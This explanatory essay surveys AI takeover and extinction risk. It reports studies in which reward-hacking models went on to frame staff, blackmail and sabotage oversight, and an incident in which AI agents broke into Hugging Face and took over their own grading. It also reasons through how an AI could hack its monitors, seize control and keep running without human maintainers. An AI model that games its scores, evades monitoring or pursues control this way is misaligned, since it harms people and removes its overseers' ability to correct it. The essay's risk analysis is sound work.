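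Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with a model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests, along with hints about how to cheat, and it was soon cheating in nearly all its attempts. They then tested it in other situations. In one, the model works for an investment firm and learns that the board will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can frame someone by making up a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the company installing a monitoring system. Across these and other tests, models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that had not.

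They could largely prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated on the programming problems, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as a model that had never learned to cheat. This supports the idea that whether bad behaviour spreads depends on what the cheating implies about the model's character. But the remedy may not be reliable. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from it, and Dubiński and colleagues found that such instructions can become a trigger for misalignment.

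Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also tried to teach it that cheating was harmless. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents in which cheating helps developers find faults in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating and kept to that view when challenged, but its stated view was a poor guide to its behavior after more training. Once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

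Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored zero on their main test of misalignment, which looks for malicious or unethical answers, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. For takeover risk, this is probably more alarming than a model calling for humanity's enslavement, because an AI that meant to seize control would need to deceive people but would not need to announce its plans.

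### A goal or a story

There is reason to doubt that the statements about enslaving and killing people reveal a goal. The same training produced both kinds of statement, but an AI with a settled plan would have to choose between them, because people it killed could not work for it. Whether a model makes these statements also depends on details that should not matter to an AI with a plan, such as whether the answer has to be a Python string. When Li and colleagues added random text to the end of the eight standard questions, the average evilness of a model's answers to the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100. A model repeating what villains say in stories would plausibly behave this way.

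A model's actions would be better evidence of its goals than its stated opinions. Suppose a model runs a simulated mine, where it can keep the human miners at work or save money by shutting off their air and using machines. Researchers could vary which choice produces more ore. If the model's goal were to exploit people, it would keep the miners even when machines produced more. If its goal were to kill people, it would shut off the air even when this reduced output. If it treated people only as a means of producing ore, it would choose whichever option produced more. If it was acting out a story, its choice would depend more on the wording, for example on whether the instructions described it as a rogue AI.

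The test would work only if the model did not realise that the miners were imaginary. Researchers could also train two models from scratch, one of them without stories about villains and robot revolts, and then train both on the insecure code. If both then called for enslaving people, the stories could not be the main cause.

Even if the statements come from stories, they could still lead to harm. A system that played the villain while running a real mine could kill the miners without having had any goal beforehand. The framing and blackmail tests, which Jose and Stastny adapted from earlier studies, show that the problem extends to actions, although both tests give the model an obvious reason to misbehave.

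### Working for the score

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the human-feedback training method used for modern chatbots, worries about AI systems that neither hate people nor imitate villains. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the text of the lecture. Christiano would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes that the real chance is much lower, and says that any number is a subjective opinion. His estimates have changed quickly. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

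Christiano's argument starts from the fact that training rewards high scores. If a model gets them by cheating, the company can penalise the cheating it detects, but this may only teach the model to hide it better. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in a closed environment when the models found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's account of what followed. The models worked out that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's systems and were giving themselves high scores. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the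 attack on Hugging Face.

As far as anyone knows, the agents had no plans for humanity. But a stronger AI that cared only about its score would have a reason to take control of much more than a test. Suppose it has taken over its own grading and gets full marks every day until somebody corrects it. If the chance of correction each day is p, it can expect about 1/p days of full marks. At 10%, that is about ten days, but if it can cut the chance to 0.1%, it is about 1,000.

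Killing everyone who might interfere would lower p, but hacking the monitoring system would work as well and might be much easier. Christiano expects such AI systems to prefer people to be distracted, or fewer people to be paying attention. He describes a snowballing takeover in which the AI takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable.

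An AI could do all this without wanting to exploit or eliminate anyone. It might pay technicians well to run the computers that store its score, and let everyone else starve. It would be indifferent in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, though its goal would be much less strange than the ones they imagine. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an earlier essay, tells a similar story about an imaginary AI named Alex. Alex's makers train it to be competent and to behave well as far as human evaluators can judge, and it ends up trying to overthrow them.

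Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that seizing the grading process can be the best option for an AI with a hard enough task. But he points out that the AI might lose interest after collecting its reward or decide that going further was too risky, and that people might notice in time. He suspects that many readers will not believe that an incident like the one in July could escalate.

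Whether the AI would lose interest depends on which scores it cares about. If it cares only about its current test, it has no reason to prevent a correction next year, but if it cares about all its future scores, it has a reason to prevent corrections for as long as it can. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have been either kind, because both would have tried to get high scores that week.

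The laboratory experiments cannot settle whether a more capable system would exploit people or eliminate them. Most of the models received extra training on only a few thousand examples, and the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues warn that unknown problems would be harder to find after longer and more varied training. None of the models controlled anything people need to live, so the experiments did not test whether a model with that control would keep people alive.

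In October, Christiano told reporters that incidents so far had done "very small-scale harms", but that similar failures in very powerful systems might do irreversible ones, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. This is an extrapolation, which he presents as a possibility. He also expects that people will soon have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, because large parts of AI development will become extremely hard for humans to follow.

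## RAND's study of what human extinction by AI would require

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they meant "everyone" literally. A collapse of society that left a few thousand survivors would not count, because the species could recover.

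Human extinction is a narrower outcome than what most people mean by AI "doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Vermeer and colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this using nuclear war, disease and climate change, three dangers often called existential, rather than estimate a probability of extinction. In 2026 Vermeer called forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" because each one depends on assumptions that nobody can test, according to Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

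A scenario has steps that readers can check, unlike a bare percentage. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of unconvincing ones would prove it, since an AI might do something that nobody had examined. History is not much help either, because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species*, human extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

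### Nuclear war, disease and heat

The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered a government that gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI that deceives officials into launching, and an AI that breaks into the control systems. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their conclusion that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that this could change if governments bring AI into the chain of decisions. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. Vermeer writes that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

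A commission of health experts convened by *The Lancet* is more pessimistic than RAND. In October 2026 it named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the only two of 17 global threats with "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission expects a nuclear war to cause famine in every region of the world. But some people could survive such a famine, so RAND's conclusion seems better supported on the strict question of extinction.

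The researchers could not determine whether disease could cause human extinction. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. For fewer than 5,000 to remain, only about one person in 1.6 million could survive. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could probably be lethal enough, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they "cannot rule out the possibility". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, is more doubtful. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions and says an attempt would be more likely to fail.

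Deliberate heating of the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving as far as the poles. The report calls releasing these gases a "true extinction threat", though its authors were unsure what AI would add, since people could do it too. Whoever tried it would have to hide a very large industrial effort from international monitoring.

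The researchers also allow that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Overall, Vermeer thinks it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone.

### What the AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues conclude that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing. They think an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

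Persuasion can partly make up for a lack of machines. In the disease scenario, the AI needs either human helpers or robots that can do most physical work. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist who quotes Vermeer claims that all three threats require human action, but the researchers allow for robots instead. Another RAND paper warns that a software update might one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into doing the work.

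To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, either as a means to another goal or because a person ordered it. This requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because most instrumental reasons for killing people would no longer apply once only a few were left. An AI that killed people to stop them switching it off would have little to fear from a few thousand survivors on remote islands. An AI that wanted forced labour would have stopped much earlier. To go after the islanders, it would have to want extinction for its own sake, want something on their islands, or worry about what their descendants might build in several hundred years. Total extinction is therefore less likely than the death of nearly everyone.

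Running without human maintainers is mainly a problem of timing, because the AI would need to do it before everyone was dead. According to the report, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. In the disease scenario, this would happen while the AI still had to find isolated communities.

How long the AI would have to keep running depends on why it was killing people. If extinction were its only goal, it would just have to outlast the last survivor, and stored fuel and spare parts might be enough for that. An AI with any other goal would need power and new chips for as long as it pursued that goal. So dependence on human maintenance should deter an AI that kills people as a means to another goal much more than one whose only goal is extinction.

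An AI's dependence on people for maintenance would protect them least if it deliberately heated the planet, because the greenhouse gases would stay in the air for centuries after the last computer stopped. The Sociable lists the minimum requirements for this scenario as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. It doesn't mention the ability to run without people, which is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's claim that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail.

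### Neither an accident nor an aim

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". In the disease scenario, somebody has to deliberately pursue the people who have isolated themselves, and in the heating scenario, somebody has to deliberately hide the factories from human observers.

These are good reasons, but deaths can also be a side effect, neither accidental nor intended, like those that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a superintelligence's industry. The point about secrecy also applies only while people can stop the AI. If it already controlled the world, it could build whatever it liked in the open.

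A rough calculation shows how its industry might then kill everyone. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose that an AI doubled that amount every year with nuclear fusion. (Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.) After a little over nine years, its industry would give off 12,000 terawatts, a tenth of what the Sun supplies. A planet's temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed:

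1.1^(1/4) ≈ 1.024

Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C, so a rise of 2.4% is about 7°C. Extra water vapour would add to that, but people could probably still live near the poles. A little over three years later, the industry would give off as much heat as the Sun supplies to Earth. The same formula then gives a rise of about 54°C, which is too hot for anyone to live outdoors anywhere.

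The result depends on how fast energy use grows. At 2% a year, it would take more than 300 years to reach 12,000 terawatts. The AI might also move its factories into space, or slow down to protect its own equipment. But machines can tolerate much more heat than people, so an AI that cared only about its machines might slow down too late to save people.

Many side effects, unlike heat, do not spread over the whole planet without anyone directing them. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz mention the fear that AI could hoard the world's resources and deprive people of food, housing or medicine. Billions might die this way, but people who grew their own food in places the AI had no use for would probably survive, at least until it needed their land.

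Vermeer's claim therefore seems right about an AI that has to act while people can still resist, but it is much weaker for an AI that no longer has to take people into account.

### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about such dangers, makes a similar point in its reply *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom take power by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. An AI could likewise take control first, perhaps using propaganda or hired people, and then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter on the reply adds that the AI would have no need to hurry, since it might stay in control for billions of years.

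The 0.01% figure understates what the conquest took. The Dutch army had already been fighting a much stronger German army for four days, and the Germans were threatening to bomb other cities. But the occupation that followed supports the Observatory's argument, because control let the Germans exploit some people and exterminate others, depending on what they wanted from each group. They used Dutch population records to find and deport the country's Jews, and murdered about three-quarters of them. They also sent around half a million Dutch men to work in Germany.

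Control would make all four of RAND's requirements easier to meet:

| What the AI needs | While people can still resist | Once the AI is in control |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of extinction | It must have this from the start | It may form this later, or people may die as a side effect |
| Control of physical systems | It must seize them without being stopped | It already has them |
| Running without maintainers | It must manage this as soon as society collapses | It can keep technicians at work while it builds replacements |
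| Persuasion and deception | It must hide its plans | It can give orders |

An AI could also use methods very different from the three that RAND examined. For instance, it could prevent human births and wait a century, much as American farmers stopped breeding horses. A commenter on the reply complains that the Observatory should have given an example of another way to kill everyone, and this slow decline would be one.

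The argument assumes that the AI stays in control. In the early years it might have rivals, and the technicians it still needed could sabotage its machines. An AI with no deadline would also be in no rush to kill anyone, and could gradually move people out of the way of its industry if it cared about them even slightly. The Observatory itself writes that the AI could cause extinction "if desired". Its reply is convincing about what such an AI could do, but doesn't explain why the AI would do it.

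The reply also criticises RAND's recommendations. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear weapons, limit the strongest greenhouse gases, improve pandemic monitoring and do more research on AI safety. The Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach. Apart from the safety research, these measures would make it harder to kill everyone but would do little to stop an AI from taking control.

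### Survival without control

Vermeer and colleagues count only extinction, so they would not count a world in which an AI rules several billion people or one in which it keeps 10,000 people as technicians. Other researchers at RAND have worked with a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. An AI in that position could demand work from people by threatening to cut off their water, and would not need to kill them all.

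Some of Vermeer's colleagues worry more about AI disempowering people than about extinction. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux describes AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens the institutions people need to lead meaningful lives. Jonathan Welburn's worst case is a society in which the owners of capital hold all the wealth and make all the decisions, though he thinks it might last generations rather than forever. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues hold that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep "meaningful agency" alongside it.

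The study also deals mainly with weapons, diseases and gases that people already understand, while many who predict extinction expect a superintelligence to invent something new. The Observatory objects that Vermeer and colleagues were trying to guess the plans of something vastly smarter than they are. This objection affects some findings more than others. A smarter AI would not get more ash out of the existing warheads, and people would still be scattered across the planet. But better engineering could remove the need for human maintainers, and then mass death would no longer shut the AI down.

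## What keeps AI chips and data centres running, and what would fail without people

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI bent on extinction would have to keep running without human maintainers. How hard that would be depends on the AI production stack, which is everything needed to make and run AI, from mines and chip factories to power plants, data centres, transport and repair. Following a single chip is the easiest way to see what people do in the stack. Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them but has no chip factories, so it relies on other companies in several countries to make them.

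### From quartz to silicon

Chip factories print circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. To make the wafers, workers melt silicon in a quartz pot, lower a seed crystal into it and slowly draw out one large crystal, which they slice and polish. The pot must be extremely pure too, or it will contaminate the silicon. The purest natural quartz known comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*.

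According to Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, two companies there mine a rock that contains quartz, feldspar and mica. They crush, wash and sort it, then purify the quartz with chemicals and heat, and at least one of them ships its product overseas for further processing. The companies are Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, which CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* describes as the only firms in the world that can supply the best grades economically and in quantity.

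In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded roads and cut off power in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and a mine there closed for several weeks. The student newspaper Old Gold & Black reported the closure and said that local quarries supply 90% of the world's high-purity quartz. Chip production continued because the makers of the quartz pots used to melt silicon had stocks.

Much of the industry's dependence on Spruce Pine is a matter of price. Goodin lists six other countries that produce high-purity quartz. In 2025 China announced reserves of over 35 million tons, which early tests found to be up to 99.998% pure, compared with more than 99.999% for Spruce Pine. Factories can also grow quartz crystals, but grown quartz costs about $200 a kilogram, while natural quartz sells for $12 at most, so hardly anyone makes pots from grown quartz. An AI that did not care about cost could switch, although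 people or machines would have to build the extra plants first.

Five companies, based in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany, meet roughly 75% of the world's demand for wafers, according to Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Siltronic, the German company, buys most of its raw silicon from a single supplier and uses up sawing wire and polishing slurry made in other factories. A new wafer plant typically takes two or three years to build.

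### Printing and packaging the chip

The wafer for an Nvidia GPU usually goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Only Samsung and Intel have technology close to its own. A wafer spends three months or more in the factory and goes through over 1,000 steps, as machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them, etch the patterns and clean the surface. Carriers on ceiling rails move the wafers between machines, so people rarely touch them. TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people, many of whom maintain the machines, trace the causes of defects and adjust the process.

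The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV machine produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and very smooth mirrors focus it on the wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. One of its current EUV machines can print 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. The first next-generation machine to meet its full specification reached a customer after almost ten years of work.

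In 2025 ASML sold 300 new lithography machines and 27 used ones, counting older types as well as EUV. Customers may have to wait for a machine because ASML ended the year with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than its total sales for the year. About a quarter of those sales came from servicing and upgrading machines customers already had. Support engineers still do the repairs, but ASML's *Financial performance* mentions that they now use AI to diagnose faults and plan preventive maintenance.

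A GPU also needs fast memory, nearly all of which is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Workers and machines then mount the processor and the memory side by side on another piece of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this for Nvidia. A shortage of packaging lines limited the supply of GPUs in 2023 and 2024, because new lines took a year or more to install. The finished package sits on a small circuit board, and Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all the insulating film used in such boards.

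A firm with a monopoly can sometimes be replaced. Another chemical company could probably learn to make the film in a few years if it had to. ASML's machines would be far harder to copy, because anyone trying would also have to reproduce the work of many of the 5,100 suppliers.

### Skills that nobody has written down

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the chip factories if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could quite possibly take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular defect. This is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that workers have but nobody has written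 down.

Lee's "decades" is a guess, and he says he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some support to the general idea. The company began building a factory there in 2021. Two years later it announced a delay because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The factory started volume production at the end of 2024. So even a company that already had the knowledge had to move people to transfer it, but with those people in place the transfer took years rather than decades.

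Restarting a factory can be slow even when all its workers are available. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and needed about six weeks to return to nearly normal output, although its staff knew the machines and could get parts from the rest of the world.

Cotra has two answers to Lee. Companies might train AI systems on the tacit knowledge before anyone disappears, since automating a skilled technician's work would be profitable. Or AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is unsure how much companies would gain from the first. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines.

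If Lee is right, the jobs that remain are the hardest to describe in advance. But an AI that had been running the factory's software could have years of records that the survivors in his thought experiment lack, because chip-making machines record enormous amounts of data about their own operation. It might know which settings a night-shift technician chose and what happened to the wafers afterwards, even if it didn't know the technician's reasons.

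The time it takes to make a chip limits how fast anyone can learn by trial and error. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an AI that needed ten full rounds of correction, one after another, would take two and a half years, however clever it was. It could run many experiments in parallel and test single steps much faster, so it might need fewer full rounds than people would, but it couldn't eliminate them by reasoning alone.

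Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, raises a harder problem for the first answer. Chip production depends on thousands of components and materials from suppliers, and nobody has much reason to train a specialised AI for each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of this work, just as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code from the same broad training. That may happen, but the robots would have to learn the jobs as well as have good hands. The researcher Heninger observes in his essay for AI Impacts that most people already have hands that could do any job in a chip factory, but they would still have to learn the job.

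### Inside the data centre

At the data centre, technicians fit the GPUs into racks and connect power, network cables and cooling pipes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 American homes, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Once it is running, a large data centre usually needs between a few dozen and a few hundred people to replace faulty parts, look after the pumps and generators, and guard the building. Many more people work for the contractors and manufacturers that the staff call when something serious breaks.

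In 2024 Meta published unusually detailed figures on failures during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 GPUs. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these stoppages, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, and only three required significant work by engineers. But a technician still has to remove a broken GPU, because software can only work around it.

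The 220 GPU and memory faults give a rough annual failure rate:

220 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 ≈ 9%

This probably overstates how many chips die, since some will have worked again after a restart or a repair. With a constant failure rate and no replacements, the share of GPUs still working would fall like this:

| Years without replacements | 9% fail each year | 3% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 97% |
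| 5 | 62% | 86% |
| 10 | 39% | 74% |
| 20 | 15% | 54% |

AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of about five to seven years. The table suggests that this is a reasonable estimate of when an owner would want new ones, but not of when an AI would stop running. The constant failure rate is also an assumption. Chips may fail faster as they age, and chips that an AI ran gently and kept cool might last much longer.

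Failures also matter less once an AI is trained. During training, thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation, so one fault can halt them all. A finished model runs as many separate copies, so a fault stops only the copy on that machine.

A network fault can do more harm than the failure of a thousand chips. In October 2021, a mistaken command during routine maintenance cut the connections between Facebook's data centres. Engineers could not reach the equipment remotely and had to go there in person, where security measures meant to keep intruders out slowed them down. The company's services were down for about six hours. An AI with no people to send and no robot in the building might have stayed cut off permanently.

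### If everyone vanished this afternoon

Nobody has tried running the world's power stations without people, so any timetable for their failure has to be estimated from how the equipment works and from past blackouts. This section assumes that no AI has prepared for the loss of human workers, which is the hardest case for the machines.

Electricity would be the first problem. A power grid has to match supply and demand second by second. Automatic controls correct small differences, but human operators decide which power stations to start and stop as demand changes over the day. Without those operators, the failure of one power station or line could cause others to fail.

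Some power stations would run out of fuel much sooner than others. A coal-fired station may have two months' worth of coal in its yard, but without drivers to bulldoze it onto the conveyor belts, the station could burn only the day's supply or so in its bunkers. Gas power stations would run for as long as the pipelines stayed pressurised. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, gets nearly all its gas by ship and stores less than two weeks' supply. A nuclear reactor needs new fuel only every 18 months to two years, but a nuclear plant usually employs 500 people or more, and its reactors shut down automatically if the grid fails. Hydroelectric stations would do best, since they need no fuel and many already run without staff on site.

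The sudden fall in demand could itself bring down a grid. Power lines that carry little current tend to push the voltage up, and equipment disconnects automatically when the voltage gets too high. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds in April 2025, after rising voltage made one generator after another disconnect. Operators needed about 16 hours to restore it, and a grid that failed with no operators to restart it would probably stay down.

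Data centres have batteries that last several minutes and diesel generators that usually have fuel for one to three days. Once the cooling pumps stopped, GPUs at full power would overheat within minutes. They have circuits that switch them off before the heat destroys them, so most would survive and could run again if power and cooling returned.

A data centre next to a dam might keep its power for longer. Its cooling would then be the weak point, because filters clog, seals leak and some systems need a constant supply of treated water. After that, servers would gradually fail, with nobody there to fit spare parts.

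| What stops | Rough time after people vanish | What could change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Most large power grids | Hours to two weeks | The share of hydropower, and whether software can balance the grid |
| Backup power | One to three days after the grid fails | The size of the fuel tanks, and how many servers switch off to save fuel |
| Cooling | Minutes after the power goes, or weeks to months if it stays on | Leaks, dirt and the water supply |
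| Servers that still have power and cooling | A few per cent to 9% of GPUs a year | A network fault could cut off all of them at once |
| Use of spare parts | At once, unless robots can fit them | The number of robots, and what they can do |
| Supply of new chips | As soon as the factories lose power | Whether anything can restart the factories before the old chips wear out |

The first two rows matter most. If no AI had prepared, nearly all the world's AI systems would probably stop within a few weeks, so the lifetime of a GPU would hardly matter.

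### What the sceptics argued in 2023

In 2023, several writers cited this dependence to argue against fears that AI would cause human extinction. Public concern about AI had risen sharply after ChatGPT's release, and in May many leading researchers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued that the server farm behind ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best if people cut the power and stopped doing repairs. He thought that machines able to sustain themselves would have to evolve from something like an artificial cell, perhaps over a billion years, and that until then the existential risk from AI was "precisely zero". The worst he expected in the meantime was that a bot would go rogue and someone would unplug it.

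Fix was right about ChatGPT in 2023, but his figure of a few seconds applies when people deliberately turn off the electricity. If people vanished, the machines would run for hours or days. His point about evolution is also weaker than it sounds, since engineers built aircraft without waiting for them to evolve. A self-sustaining industry would not have to resemble a cell, because a power station, a repair robot and a chip factory could keep one another running even if none of them could reproduce alone.

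In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill people if machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction, the laying of internet cables and all the logistics in between. No such economy existed, and they thought one unlikely for the foreseeable future because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. Until one did, a superintelligence would presumably see that it depended on people, as people depend on plants for oxygen, and try to preserve them.

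The comparison with plants is a good one, but it suggests people would have little protection. Humanity depends on plants in general, but that has not saved any particular forest. People have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the end of the last ice age and still have plenty of oxygen. An AI might likewise depend on human technicians without having any use for most other people.

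Richards and colleagues also argued that the road to full automation would be long and that each major step would give people a chance to intervene. "Data centers do not build themselves," they wrote. This was true in 2023 and still is. But people might not use those chances to intervene, because each step would also make money for someone. If data-centre owners are eager to buy robots that repair servers, for example, nobody would need to develop those robots in secret.

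That year, Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. In the comments, he imagined an AI trying to build an army in secret with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. If it chose an uninhabited island instead, it would first have to build ports and airports, which could take years, and governments would notice the deliveries. An AI that tried to build a secret chip industry would face the same difficulties.

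In a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Heninger argued that an AI that depended on people would have reason not to kill everyone, because it would destroy itself if it did so before learning to do their work. He warned against testing whether it had learned enough by asking it to design a probe that could copy itself in space, because a successful design would show it how to survive without people.

One reader of the essay complains that Heninger never tries to solve the problems he lists from the AI's position, and so misses some obvious ways to reduce them. Most replies to the argument start from this objection.

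### Starting again with what is left

An AI could still strike before it had its own chip factories if it expected to build them in time. Heninger calls killing people without that assurance an unacceptable gamble with the future, but waiting also carries risk. Suppose an AI cares only about surviving and thinks people are 30% likely to shut it down or replace it while it waits for better robots. If waiting would otherwise make it safe, it would do better to strike now as long as its chance of failing to rebuild was below 30%.

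This reply is logically sound, but it depends on a number that the AI could not easily know, because nobody has ever rebuilt an advanced industry from its remains without the people who ran it. An AI might be overconfident and strike too early, which would still harm people, or it might be cautious and wait.

A second reply is that the machines would need much less electricity once people were gone. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so in theory, fuel that would supply the whole world for a month could run the data centres alone for more than five years. An AI that controlled the grid's computers could disconnect whole cities and run only a few power stations close to the data centres it kept running.

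This reply is right about the amount of fuel, but it depends on the AI already controlling the grid and having some way to move the fuel. Otherwise, heaters, refrigerators and street lamps would keep drawing power, and the coal would stay in the yard with nothing to drive the bulldozer. An AI that had prepared with remote-controlled vehicles might manage both tasks, so the reply is much more convincing for an attack that the AI planned than for the sudden disappearance in the timetable above.

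The boldest reply is that an AI could survive without the grid. In this scenario, an AI as capable as a brilliant human engineer runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two simple robots. Everyone is dead, so it can take whatever it finds. Each salvaged chip and panel lets it run another copy of itself, and the robots repair each other and build more robots from old cars. Making new chips would take a long time, but with no people left, the AI would not need to hurry.

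Power would not be the main obstacle. A GPU and the equipment around it need about 1 kilowatt. A 400-watt solar panel produces about 80 watts on average, allowing for night and cloud, so each GPU would need 12 or 13 panels and some batteries. By the end of 2024, people had installed the equivalent of roughly five billion such panels worldwide, and panels usually last 25 to 30 years. Most rooftop systems shut down when the grid does, but an electrician with ordinary parts could rewire them, and perhaps a robot could too.

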